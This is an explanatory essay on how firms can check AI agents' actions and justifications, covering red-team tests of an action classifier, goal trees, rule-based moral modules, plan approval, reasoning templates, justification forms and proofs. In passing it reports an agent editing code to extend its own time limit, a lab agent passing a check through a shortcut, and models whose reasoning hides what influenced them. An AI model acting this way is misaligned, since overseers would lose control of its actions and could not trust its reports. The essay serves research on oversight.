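The manager can find out how reliable a checker is without reviewing its everyday decisions. The firm can plant dangerous commands among ordinary ones and count how many the checker blocks. If it blocks 90 out of 100, its true success rate on commands like these is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. This test takes the same effort whether the agent carries out 400 actions a month or 400,000. It should include harmless lookalikes, such as those Wu and colleagues built, so that the firm can count false alarms too.

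The same test works for debate. The firm can give the critic a justification with a known false step and see whether the critic objects. The test matters because the manager hears about a mistake only if the critic disputes it, and two copies of one model might both overlook the same faulty date conversion.

Planted tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of. Anthropic asked Apollo Research to attack auto mode and used the successful attacks to improve it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that the attacks were artificial and that the figure does not apply to ordinary use. An average miss rate is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who finds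 one weakness and keeps using it.

Outsiders can test auto mode only to a limited extent. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, had to measure it inside Claude Code because Anthropic does not release auto mode's source code or offer it separately. When the instruction to take an action was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action tested. This roughly follows from its design, since the classifier looks for authorisation in the user's messages, but anyone who can write in the user's name may therefore be able to get past the check.

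Test results also go out of date. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the error rates that Anthropic published for the earlier model may no longer hold. A firm should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

Even a well-tested checker will miss some dangerous actions, and for a few actions even one miss is unacceptable. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the database job, the checker would then review only the 396 routine actions.

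## Plans, goals and rules that the agent acts from

So far, the agent has written its own reasons, and a person or a program has had to check them. A firm can instead settle part of the reasoning before the work begins, using a plan, goal tree, rule set, template or proof format. This field might call these pre-built reasoning structures. The agent fills in some of them to support a decision it has already made. With others, software works out the action from the structure, so the reasons exist before anyone asks for them.

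Suppose the firm writes a rule that its program may erase only backups more than 90 days old, and the program erases one that is 120 days old. The program doesn't have to write a justification, because the manager can look up the rule and the backup's date.

The manager also reads a rule only once, however many actions it governs. Reading twenty 50-word rules would take about four minutes, compared with 2 hours and 48 minutes for the 400 justifications. Somebody has to write and test the rules first. If that takes ten hours, the firm recovers the time during its fourth migration.

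Another advantage is that an explanation taken from the structure that produced the action should automatically be faithful, though this depends on how much of the action the structure determines.

### Reading a reason off a goal tree

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs built around what the agent takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which course of action it has committed to. Their developers write out the ways of reaching each goal as a tree. Depending on the goal, the agent must either complete every branch below it or choose one. A branch may also have a condition that must hold before the agent can take it.

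Part of a tree for the database job might look like this:

- Move the customer records (do in order)
  - Fill the new customer table (do in order)
    - Read a batch of records, *if the old database is readable*
    - Deal with a possible duplicate (choose one)
      - Leave the record out, *if its email address matches a record already copied*
      - Copy the record and flag it, *if the new table has a column for flags*
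  - Check the record counts

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how software can extract an explanation from such a tree. The software collects desires, which are the goals above the action, and beliefs, which are the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach that action and any failed conditions that ruled out an alternative. It also collects what Winikoff calls valuings, which are preferences for the chosen branch over other available ones.

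Suppose the agent leaves out customer Maria Lind's record, although the new table has a column for flags. The explanation has five parts. The agent's goal was to move the customer records, and its subgoal was to fill the new table. It could read the old database. Lind's email address matched one in a record already copied. The agent preferred leaving a record out to copying and flagging it.

No language model has to write this explanation. The manager can read it once for all 30 missing records, because the same branch handled each of them. The manager can see that the condition compares only email addresses, so it catches married couples who share one. Adding dates of birth to the condition corrects every later case.

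The tree does not include the reason for the preference. Perhaps the developer wanted a tidy table, or perhaps nobody thought about couples. Developers can label each branch with its effects on things the agent values, such as cost or quality, which would explain some preferences more precisely. But they have to do this for every choice, and the labels will still omit any effect they did not foresee.

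### Why this and not that?

The manager already knows most of the five parts of the explanation, including that the agent was supposed to move the records. The manager wants to know why the agent left this one out instead of flagging it. Philosophers and psychologists call this a contrastive question, and Winikoff uses it to filter explanations. Leaving the record out and flagging it serve the same goals and follow the same reading of the batch, so the filter removes three parts. The remaining two are that the email address matched and that the agent preferred leaving a record out to flagging it.

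Winikoff gives the example of an agent that uses its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why it fetched its own card, the agent gives six factors, including the absence of a colleague called Ann, who has a better coffee machine in her office, and a preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, it gives only two: it had a card and preferred to use its own.

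To test how much this filter shortens explanations in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one was, so the filter saves the manager the most reading when the full explanation is longest.

Winikoff then tested the explanations in an online survey, keeping 104 of the 161 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read six short scenarios about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping a rescue team. About a third saw full explanations, a third saw contrastive ones and a third saw none.

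People trusted both the robot and the drone more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind of explanation produced reliably more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read nothing. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can lower confidence.

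The survey is decent evidence for giving the shorter answer once somebody has asked, but it does not support volunteering explanations. It also concerns trust in two systems that Winikoff regards as trustworthy. An overseer needs to know whether an explanation exposes a bad action, and the survey did not include any bad actions.

A contrastive answer also depends on guessing the right alternative. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained that it had a spatula. That answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at all would want to know that the first side was cooked. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, but this helps only if the alternative is in the tree. If the manager asks why the agent didn't merge the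 two records, the software has no branch for merging to compare.

### When duties conflict

An agent may also need rules about what it must not do on the way to its goal, and these can conflict with the goal or with each other. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated robot that shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants, and a more important rule never to leave with anything it has not paid for. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

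When the robot is asked why it didn't take everything, it works out what would have happened if it had. It answers that it could have picked up both items and paid for only one, but that this would have broken the more important rule. Kasenberg and colleagues showed dialogues to 89 people, who found these answers easier to understand than two cruder versions, one that didn't name the rules and one that stated them in logic barely translated into ordinary language.

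A strict ranking like this is easy to explain because no number of wanted items can excuse one theft. Many duties can't be ranked so strictly, because a small harm may be worth accepting for a large benefit. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that makes such trade-offs while looking after an elderly person. The robot scores each possible action against seven duties, where 2 means that the action satisfies the duty a great deal and −2 means that it violates it a great deal.

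Suppose it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has reminded the patient, and the patient has refused. The robot could warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, or it could go back to waiting for its next task. Warning does more to prevent harm, but waiting scores higher on doing good to the patient. The robot compares the options with a principle that has ten clauses, each of which sets minimum differences between two actions. One clause settles this case:

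| Duty | Warn | Wait | Difference | Minimum difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Respect the patient's autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Stay ready for work | 0 | −1 | 1 | −4 |

Both actions score zero on the other three duties, which also meets the clause's minimums. Warning therefore meets the minimum for every duty, so the robot prefers it to waiting. None of the ten clauses ranks waiting above warning. Notifying the overseer at once would prevent as much harm as a warning but violate the patient's autonomy more, so the robot prefers warning to notifying as well.

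Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into a formal argument. Each action that satisfies some duty has an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's consequences are acceptable. If a clause ranks a different action higher, that ranking attacks the assumption. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the robot can justify the warning and explain that preventing harm decided the matter, because it outweighed the losses to the patient's good and autonomy. The comparison leaves out duties on which two actions score equally.

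A nurse who reads this doesn't need to study seven scores for each of six actions, and can disagree with something specific, for example by arguing that autonomy should count for more. But the explanation leaves out where the scores came from. The robot calculates them from ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medicine, and none of these facts identifies the medicine. In Liao and colleagues' version, refusing a vitamin pill and refusing a heart drug would produce the same scores and the same explanation.

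### Separating what is allowed from what works

Both of these robots choose from short lists of actions. A language model can write almost anything, so nobody can score all its options in advance. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose writing down only the moral part of the decision. They object that most AI agents mix moral limits and the pursuit of a goal in a single procedure, which makes it hard to see why the agent acted or to correct it. Their design, GRACE, divides the work:

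1. A moral module applies written reasons to the situation and lists the types of action that are permissible, such as reporting a risk of harm.
2. A decision-making module, which can be a language model, chooses the particular action that best serves the agent's goal within those limits.
3. A guard compares the chosen action with the permitted types and blocks it if it does not fit.

The reasons take the form of defaults, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. A person or committee called the moral advisor can add new ones. Jahn and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that has a default to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module requires the agent to protect it, and the agent does nothing.

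The advisor objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a default rule to report such risks and gives it priority over privacy. In the next such case, the agent may raise the alarm. If it then tries to call a number, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

The manager could use the same arrangement for the database. One default would be to remove duplicates, and a stronger one would be to preserve the only copy of any record. The manager could approve both defaults without reading how the language model chose its commands. When the agent tried to erase the old database, the guard would have to block it, because 30 records existed nowhere else.

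The guard can do this only if it has information about where each record exists. Jahn and colleagues accept that deciding whether an action fits a permitted type may be a matter of probability, depending on the setting. A similar judgement is needed at the start, to decide whether a patient's message counts as a foreseeable risk. For example, "I can't go on like this" might be a warning or a complaint about a job. An overseer can inspect the written reasons, but a mistake in applying them may come from a neural network that the overseer cannot inspect.

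Early versions of GRACE exist for reinforcement learning and for language models. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance, how much computing they require and how good the justifications are, so for now the case for GRACE is based on its design.

### Approving a plan

Most people who use an agent today may well see a plan, but they will never see a goal tree or a table of duties. In co-planning, the agent drafts the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, the user edits or approves it, and the agent carries it out.

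A plan is much shorter than a record of the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read. A plan for the same task would fit in a paragraph. Users also seem willing to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of them.

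*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in the planning helps. In the study, 248 people used an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model long since overtaken, to carry out six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. Some participants could add, delete, edit or split the steps of the plan, while others had to accept the agent's draft. Separately, some approved or corrected each action as the agent worked, while others let it run. This produced four groups, one for each combination.

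Three of the six draft plans were flawed. The researchers counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top mark, or distrusted one that experts had marked lower. They expected people who worked on a plan to become better judges of it, much as someone who debugs a program learns where it is weak.

Taking part in the planning and the work helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors, which could improve the results. But it did not make their trust more accurate, and He and colleagues think plausible plans may have misled them. Taking part was mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. In some tasks, it made the plan worse. An approved plan may therefore be better than the agent's first draft, but the approval is weak evidence that the plan is right.

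The agent in the study turned each main step of the plan into a single action, so if a step contained two actions, the agent could omit one. For example, someone moving a database might see nothing wrong with the step "Confirm the record counts and erase the old backups" and approve it. An agent of this type might then erase the backups without confirming the counts.

Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent can misread the goal when it writes the plan and can depart from the plan when it acts. Approving the plan gives the user a chance to catch a misreading, but not a later departure.

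In one clear case, a biology laboratory testing agents on its own research tasks asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average those averages across the group. The agent instead used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

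Suppose five flies move at these invented speeds: 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres a second. The average is 14, and an agent that measures only the third fly also gets 14. If it had measured only the fifth, its answer would have been 29 per cent too high. Someone who approved a sensible plan and then checked the answer would have found nothing wrong. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went back through the steps.

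Plans also change during the work. The manager may approve a plan to copy the tables, compare the counts and erase the old database. If a copy fails, the agent may write a new plan that omits the comparison. Some products display the plan as it changes, but the manager then has to spend the time watching it that approval was supposed to save.

A more detailed plan leaves less room for such departures. The laboratory argued about how much of its method to put into the agent's instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones used more tokens and so cost more. Passi and Singh warn that a user who has to spell out everything loses much of the benefit of delegating. For each of the four irreversible actions, the manager could specify the exact command and what must be true before the agent runs it, and then cover the copying in a line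 or two.

### Are these reasons faithful by construction?

The argument for automatic faithfulness is that an explanation gives the real reason for an action if it comes from the structure that produced the action.

This kind of explanation works when the agent's plans, goals and rules determine its action, which anyone with access to the software can confirm. Researchers have to infer a language model's reasons from hints and repeated samples, but they can change one of the care robot's reasons and recalculate. If warning the patient did as much harm as waiting, with a score of −1 instead of 1, the same ten clauses would favour waiting, so the harm score did decide the robot's choice.

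Even then, a person can introduce an error when putting the reasons into English. Winikoff's software extracted the explanations for the survey, but a person worded them. In two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, yet the full explanation mentions a task to guide the first responder. The mismatch may come from an odd label in the tree or a mistake in the wording, but either way, participants read a reason that did not match the situation.

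The argument fails where a language model fills in the steps. If the approved plan contains the step "remove duplicates", that step is the real reason the agent removed something, but it doesn't explain why the agent removed Maria Lind, because the model had to decide what counts as a duplicate. An agent that cited only the plan would be telling the truth but leaving out that decision, which is what matters here. The developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work overlooked such decisions.

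A language model may also bypass the structure. Passi and Singh recall that the software company Sakana AI set time limits on experiments run by its research agent, the AI Scientist. When some experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit does not restrict the agent's actions if the agent can rewrite it. Read-only access to the old database would restrict them, provided that the agent cannot change its own permissions.

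Winikoff suggests the method might extend to agents without a goal tree. Researchers would model such an agent's observed behaviour and ascribe beliefs and intentions to it. These might predict the agent well, but they would be inferences from what it did, so the guarantee would not apply.

A reason can also be faithful but incomplete. The clauses in the care robot's principle came from a program that generalised from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. Liao and colleagues leave representing the link between the principle and those cases to future work. A nurse can therefore find out which clause led the robot to choose a warning, but not which cases led to that clause or whether they resembled this patient's.

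Ordinary rules have the same problem. The program that keeps backups for 90 days can cite its rule accurately, but if the firm adopted that rule for a tax inspection that ended years ago, the citation won't help the manager decide whether to keep the rule. Someone writing a rule would need only a minute or two to add their name and a sentence about its purpose, which may be impossible to reconstruct later.

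The hardest cases are those that no rule settles. Suppose the patient in the park adds, "Please do not intervene in my plan." GRACE now has a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The moral module permits both, and the guard would accept either. The decision-making module has to choose, perhaps by estimating how likely the patient is to come to harm. The written reasons therefore do not determine the most serious decision in the example.

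An agent can at least disclose when it has no further reason for its choice. When asked why it bought the glasses, the shopping robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, and it can describe buying the watch instead. Liao and colleagues similarly accept that if one clause favours each of two actions over the other, the robot has no ethical justification for choosing between them.

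With two such robots, the stakes may be low enough to pick either option, but the database agent should stop. If the firm had told it to remove duplicates and to preserve the only copy of every record, but had not ranked these rules, it could ask the manager one question covering all 30 records. The manager's answer could then set the priority between the rules, so the agent would not have to ask again.

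## Templates, forms and proofs that the agent fills in

A firm can also set the format of the agent's reasons in advance and let the agent fill in the content. The agent might follow a stored outline while it thinks, complete the same short form for every action, or attach a proof that a program can check. Goal trees and rules help determine what an agent does, so a reason taken from them may well be the real one. A blank form makes reasons quicker to write, compare and check, but it doesn't determine what the agent does, so the agent can act for one reason and enter another.

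### Reusing stored reasoning

Reasoning makes up most of what many models write. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) cites data from August 2026 in which reasoning accounted for 75.1 per cent of Claude Fable 5's generated tokens and 84.9 per cent of GLM 5.2's. Some of this reasoning repeats earlier work. For example, an agent that works out how to convert dates for one table may work it out again for the next.

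A reasoning template is a stored outline of how to approach a type of problem. In *Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024), a model builds its own template. It starts with 40 general approaches, such as breaking a problem into parts, then selects the useful ones, rewords them to suit the task and arranges them as a list of named blanks. This takes three calls to the model for each type of task. The model then solves every problem of that type by filling in the blanks.

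With these templates, GPT-4's accuracy on 23 hard tasks rose from 75 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought to 81 per cent. On competition maths, it rose only from 71 to 73 per cent. The method needed one call per problem, whereas methods that voted among several attempts needed 10 to 40. But each call was longer than with an ordinary chain of thought, so the templates saved computation only compared with voting. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) also built reusable templates in *Buffer of Thoughts*.

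Zhou and colleagues examined the maths templates that another model, PaLM 2-L, wrote. Human experts could follow 87.5 per cent of them to a correct solution. About three quarters of the model's failures came from calculation mistakes, so an overseer who checked only whether the template was sensible would have missed most of the failures.

Later methods store shorter notes and use fewer tokens than ordinary reasoning. In *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), a model solves a problem, criticises its solution and writes down any reusable lesson as a "behaviour", a short instruction with a name. One behaviour is to count possibilities digit by digit, to avoid missing any or counting them twice. Software finds the behaviours relevant to a new problem and adds them to the prompt. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 46 per cent on maths tests, with similar or better accuracy.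 When a model used behaviours to improve its own earlier answers, it was more accurate than with a simpler method of revision, but it also wrote more.

The model often names the behaviour it is using, so an overseer can look it up. But for one maths test, Didolkar and colleagues collected behaviours from wrong solutions as well as right ones, so a behaviour's presence in the collection doesn't show that it is sound. They also trained models on solutions written using behaviours. Those models no longer need the behaviours in their prompts, which saves more tokens but leaves the overseer without a list of the instructions behind an answer.

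*Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reusing earlier reasoning steps led to up to 40 per cent fewer output tokens and 59 per cent lower cost, without a loss of accuracy. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported more mixed results. Its notes are cards with five headings: when to use the method, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and what the risks are.

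| Model | Tokens, maths | Accuracy, maths (points) | Tokens, coding | Accuracy, coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −18.5% | +0.7 | −15.5% | −0.3 |
| Doubao Seed | −59.1% | −0.2 | −10.3% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −22.4% | 0 | +1.9% | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −20.6% | +1.8 | −33.9% | +2.4 |

The cards helped only when the collection was very large. On 500 maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.6 per cent without cards, 85.2 per cent with a collection of 2,500 and 91.2 per cent with 93,000. A firm that wrote a few hundred cards about its own databases might therefore make its agent worse.

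A large collection also takes a lot of computing to build, because a model first has to solve the problems that the cards come from. GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 1,257 tokens on a maths problem without cards and 976 with them, a saving of 281. If the 93,000 source problems took as many tokens as the test problems, the model would have to solve about 416,000 more before the cards saved as many tokens as the source problems used. A firm that moves a database every few years would never reach that number, though it could use somebody else's collection. When Zhao and colleagues tried cards from a separate collection of contest problems, accuracy improved in 13 of 25 combinations of model and test, and cost fell in 20.

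### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Zhou, Didolkar, Zhao and their colleagues measured accuracy and the amount of computing used, but not whether a monitor could still detect what had influenced an answer. The closest evidence comes from models trained to reason briefly.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models in three ways. One method cut off any reasoning that exceeded a limit, another asked for a particular length, and the last rewarded solutions for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. The researchers then measured how much the chain of thought helped another model predict the trained model's answer to a similar question:

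gain = (*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *a* is the predictor's accuracy with or without the chain of thought. If the chain of thought raises accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, the gain is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5 per cent of the possible improvement.

The researchers treat this gain as a measure of faithfulness. It fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it predicted diabetes in about a quarter of its attempts on patients with normal glucose, though its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor.

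Monitorability was less affected. When the prompt contained information about a user's views, monitors could still detect the influence of that information in reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. When a medical question contained a misleading remark about what colleagues believed or what doctors usually diagnosed, monitorability fell only slightly for most trained models. But under the tightest length limit, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 on the zero-to-one scale used for hint tests, in one case from 0.87 to 0.62.

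Some of the shortened texts omitted the remark. Others presented it as support for a conclusion the model had supposedly reached on medical grounds, with phrases such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". OpenAI saw a similar pattern in Astra's reasoning.

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) describes another training method, which roughly halved the length of maths solutions. The average number of phrases associated with checking fell from 7.1 to 2.4. These are keyword counts, so the model may have cut repetition and kept the checks that mattered.

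None of this work tested templates or agents. A template might do less harm than a length penalty, because it gives the model a shorter way to do the task without penalizing it for explaining. But it could leave part of the reasoning unrecorded. An agent that follows a card with the instruction "match customers by email address" doesn't need to write down why an email address is enough. The firm should therefore save the cards the agent received along with the record of what it did.

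### A form for one database action

A justification form has fixed fields that the agent completes for each action. When the agent leaves Maria Lind's record out of the new database, it might enter the following:

| Field | Agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Leave out record 20417 (Maria Lind) |
| Instruction followed | "Remove duplicates" |
| Evidence | Same email address as record 20416 (Jonas Lind), already copied |
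| What would make this wrong | The records belong to two different people |
| Check for that | None |
| How to undo it | Copy the record again while the old database exists |

The manager can read this in about 13 seconds. The most useful entry is "None", because the agent has named a way it could be wrong and admitted that it did not rule it out. The manager could sort all 400 forms by that field and start with the actions that had no check, which would be much harder with 400 paragraphs. The Microsoft display that listed an agent's assumptions had a similar purpose.

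Software can confirm some of the entries without the manager. It can look up both records, compare the addresses and search the log for any check the agent claims to have made. The log search matters because the agent can write "Compared dates of birth" as easily as "None", even if it never compared them.

*HCI-EDM* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes a stricter format. Every explanation must cite a past episode in which the agent did something similar and scored well. If no episode is similar enough with a high enough score, the software blocks the explanation and reports uncertainty. In a simulation of 120 delivery-planning episodes, 91 per cent of these explanations were independently verifiable, compared with 43 per cent of chain-of-thought explanations. The simulated overseers made decisions in 20.7 seconds instead of 42.3, but these times are not evidence about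 people.

Another flaw in the format, which better testing would not fix, is that the system's long-term memory keeps only the episodes that scored well. If a way of removing duplicates worked in 3 of 30 attempts, the agent could cite one of the three successes, and the manager would not learn about the 27 failures. A form that relies on past cases needs a field for how often the method failed.

### Filling in the form after the decision

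An agent can fill in a form while it is deciding or afterwards. If it does so while deciding, the entries may affect the decision, but the format may also interfere with its reasoning. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025) compared reasoning plans in prose with plans in JSON, a format of named fields that software can read. On 200 competition maths problems, one model got 75.5 per cent right with prose plans and 63.5 per cent with JSON, and another got 76.5 and 67.5 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so a newer one might lose less accuracy.

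A developer could avoid this loss much as Kim and Lee did, by letting the agent reason freely before it fills in the form. But the agent would then be explaining its reasoning after the fact, and it may leave out the real reason. Something like this happened in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), in which a small model was told to explain its answers briefly. In several examples, its reasoning linked the answer to a cue in the prompt, but its brief explanation omitted the link. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

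An AI system can even fill in the reason for someone else's action. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, wanted to train agents to give a reason before each action, but their records of people playing a household game and using a shopping site contained only the actions. They asked GPT-4o to supply brief reasons based only on what the person could have seen by that point. In the example they gave it, someone uses a key on a locked door, and the reason given is that the key might open it.

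That reason is sensible, but GPT-4o had no access to what the person was thinking. It would have given the same reason for someone who was trying every object in turn.

Later in the training, a teacher model used secret information, such as an object's location, to correct the agent's mistakes. Choudhury and Sodhi told the teacher to recommend a better action but to justify it on general grounds, without revealing the secret. In one case, the teacher had been given the location of a phone, which was on a particular desk, and the reason it gave for searching there was that people often leave phones on desks. That reason is true and supports the action, but the teacher recommended the desk because it had the phone's location.

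The instruction made sense because the trained agent would never have the secret information and needed reasons it could use without it. The agent's success rate in unfamiliar household games rose from 65.7 to 91.8 per cent. In a separate comparison, an agent whose teacher used the secrets freely succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The trained agent writes its reason before it acts, so the general reasons may actually guide what it does.

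The method gives an overseer reason to be wary of forms, though, because a completed field looks the same whether the model filled in a reason without knowing the cause of its action or knew the cause and left it out.

### Standard reasons in court

Officials also give reasons in standard wording, and courts have had to decide when that is enough. In *Yağcı and Sargın v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights criticised a Turkish court that had repeatedly extended two men's detention in almost identical, "stereotyped" terms. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Vavilov* (2019) that reasons which only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and state a conclusion rarely help a reviewing court see why the official reached it.

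Courts allow officials to give short reasons and reuse standard wording. In *South Bucks v Porter*, a 2004 planning case, the House of Lords accepted that reasons can be brief if they let the reader understand the decision and how the official resolved the main points in dispute. By that standard, "Removed as a duplicate under the data policy" would be inadequate for Maria Lind. "Same email address as record 20416, dates of birth not compared" is hardly longer, but it connects the rule to her case and gives her something to challenge.

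A specific reason can still be false. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said that it would help to enforce voting rights law. Nothing in the wording of this explanation would have revealed a problem. But the record of how he reached the decision showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his department had then looked for another agency to request it. After comparing the explanation with this record, the Supreme Court concluded in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the matter back.

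US courts also generally refuse to uphold an agency's decision on grounds that its lawyers thought of later. A firm could apply the same principle by having its software lock each form before the agent acts. This would prevent the agent from revising its reasons after the result was known, but the reasons could still be false when it entered them.

### Proofs that software can check

A proof avoids the question of motive altogether. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a program from a supplier it doesn't trust. It works as follows:

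1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which is a set of precise rules such as which parts of memory a program may use.
2. The supplier writes a program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out from the program itself exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checking program confirms that every line of the proof follows from earlier lines or accepted rules, and that the proof establishes the required statement.

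If the check succeeds, the program can run without anyone monitoring it for policy violations. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may be difficult. The supplier doesn't have to be honest, and a program that somebody alters on the way either fails the check or still obeys the policy. Necula and Peter Lee first demonstrated the idea on packet filters, which are small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system.

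Suppose the database agent writes a program to copy the customer records, and the firm requires proof that no customer will be lost. Somebody has to turn "no customer will be lost" into a formal statement. One attempt might be:

∀*r* ∈ Old, ∃*s* ∈ New: email(*s*) = email(*r*)

This means that for every record *r* in the old database, the new one contains some record *s* with the same email address. The agent can prove this because its program leaves out a record only when it has already copied another with the same address. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, but the new database is missing 30 people who shared an address with someone already copied.

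If the firm uses customer numbers instead of email addresses, no valid proof exists, because the program can leave out a customer number. The agent would have to change the program or ask the manager. So whether the proof catches the mistake depends on one word in the formal statement. The manager can read that statement in seconds and doesn't need to read the proof, which could be thousands of lines long.

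Recent proposals apply the same idea to AI. Erik Meijer argued in 2025 that agents should have to prove their planned actions are safe before software lets them proceed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components for a safety guarantee: a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. A proof that every customer number reaches the new database might assume that nobody adds customers during the copying. If a salesperson adds one, the proof remains valid but its conclusion may be false.

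Many questions about an agent's actions also have no agreed formal version. The firm could prove that an email goes to every customer exactly once, but not that customers will understand it. Even a perfect proof doesn't explain why the agent chose this program over a faster one, so it can't help the manager predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

### Testing whether a form hides the reason

The manager suspects that the agent postponed a large table because of its failed checks, although the agent entered "busy network" in the form. The firm can test this by changing each possible cause separately. It makes a copy of the job as it stood just before the decision and runs the agent from that point 20 times under each of four conditions. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

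| Network | Table's checks | Agent postpones the table |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | Failed | 19 of 20 |
| Busy | Passed | 2 of 20 |
| Quiet | Failed | 18 of 20 |
| Quiet | Passed | 1 of 20 |

A failed check raises the rate of postponement by 85 percentage points on average, while a busy network raises it by 5. The form should therefore mention the failed checks. If the agent postpones the table on a quiet network and enters a new excuse, it is changing its reason to fit the decision.

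Hint tests work similarly, but this version also tests the reason the agent gave. However, it requires somebody to guess the true cause. If the agent had postponed the table because of its name, none of these four conditions would reveal that.

If the agent completes the form before it acts, the firm can change an entry and see whether the action changes. For example, it might replace "Check for that: None" with "Check for that: dates of birth differ". An agent that uses the form should then keep Maria Lind's record. If it still leaves the record out, that field probably has little effect on its decision. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) proposes this kind of test for single steps in a chain of thought, such as the result of a check. Older tests often cut the whole text short, so they can't show which parts the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning*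 (2026) adds that training can make intermediate steps matter more to the answer, which suggests that developers could use training to improve a form that fails the test.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' method would also work for forms. The firm could ask a reviewer to predict what the agent will do with another pair of customers who share an email address, first without the Lind form and then with it. If the predictions don't improve, the reviewer has learned nothing new from the form about how the agent decides.

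An easier test is to ask the agent to complete the form for the opposite action. In Maria Lind's case, the agent would have to justify copying the record. There may be good arguments on both sides, so two persuasive forms don't prove that either is dishonest. But if reviewers find both forms equally convincing for most records, a convincing form is no reason to approve an action.

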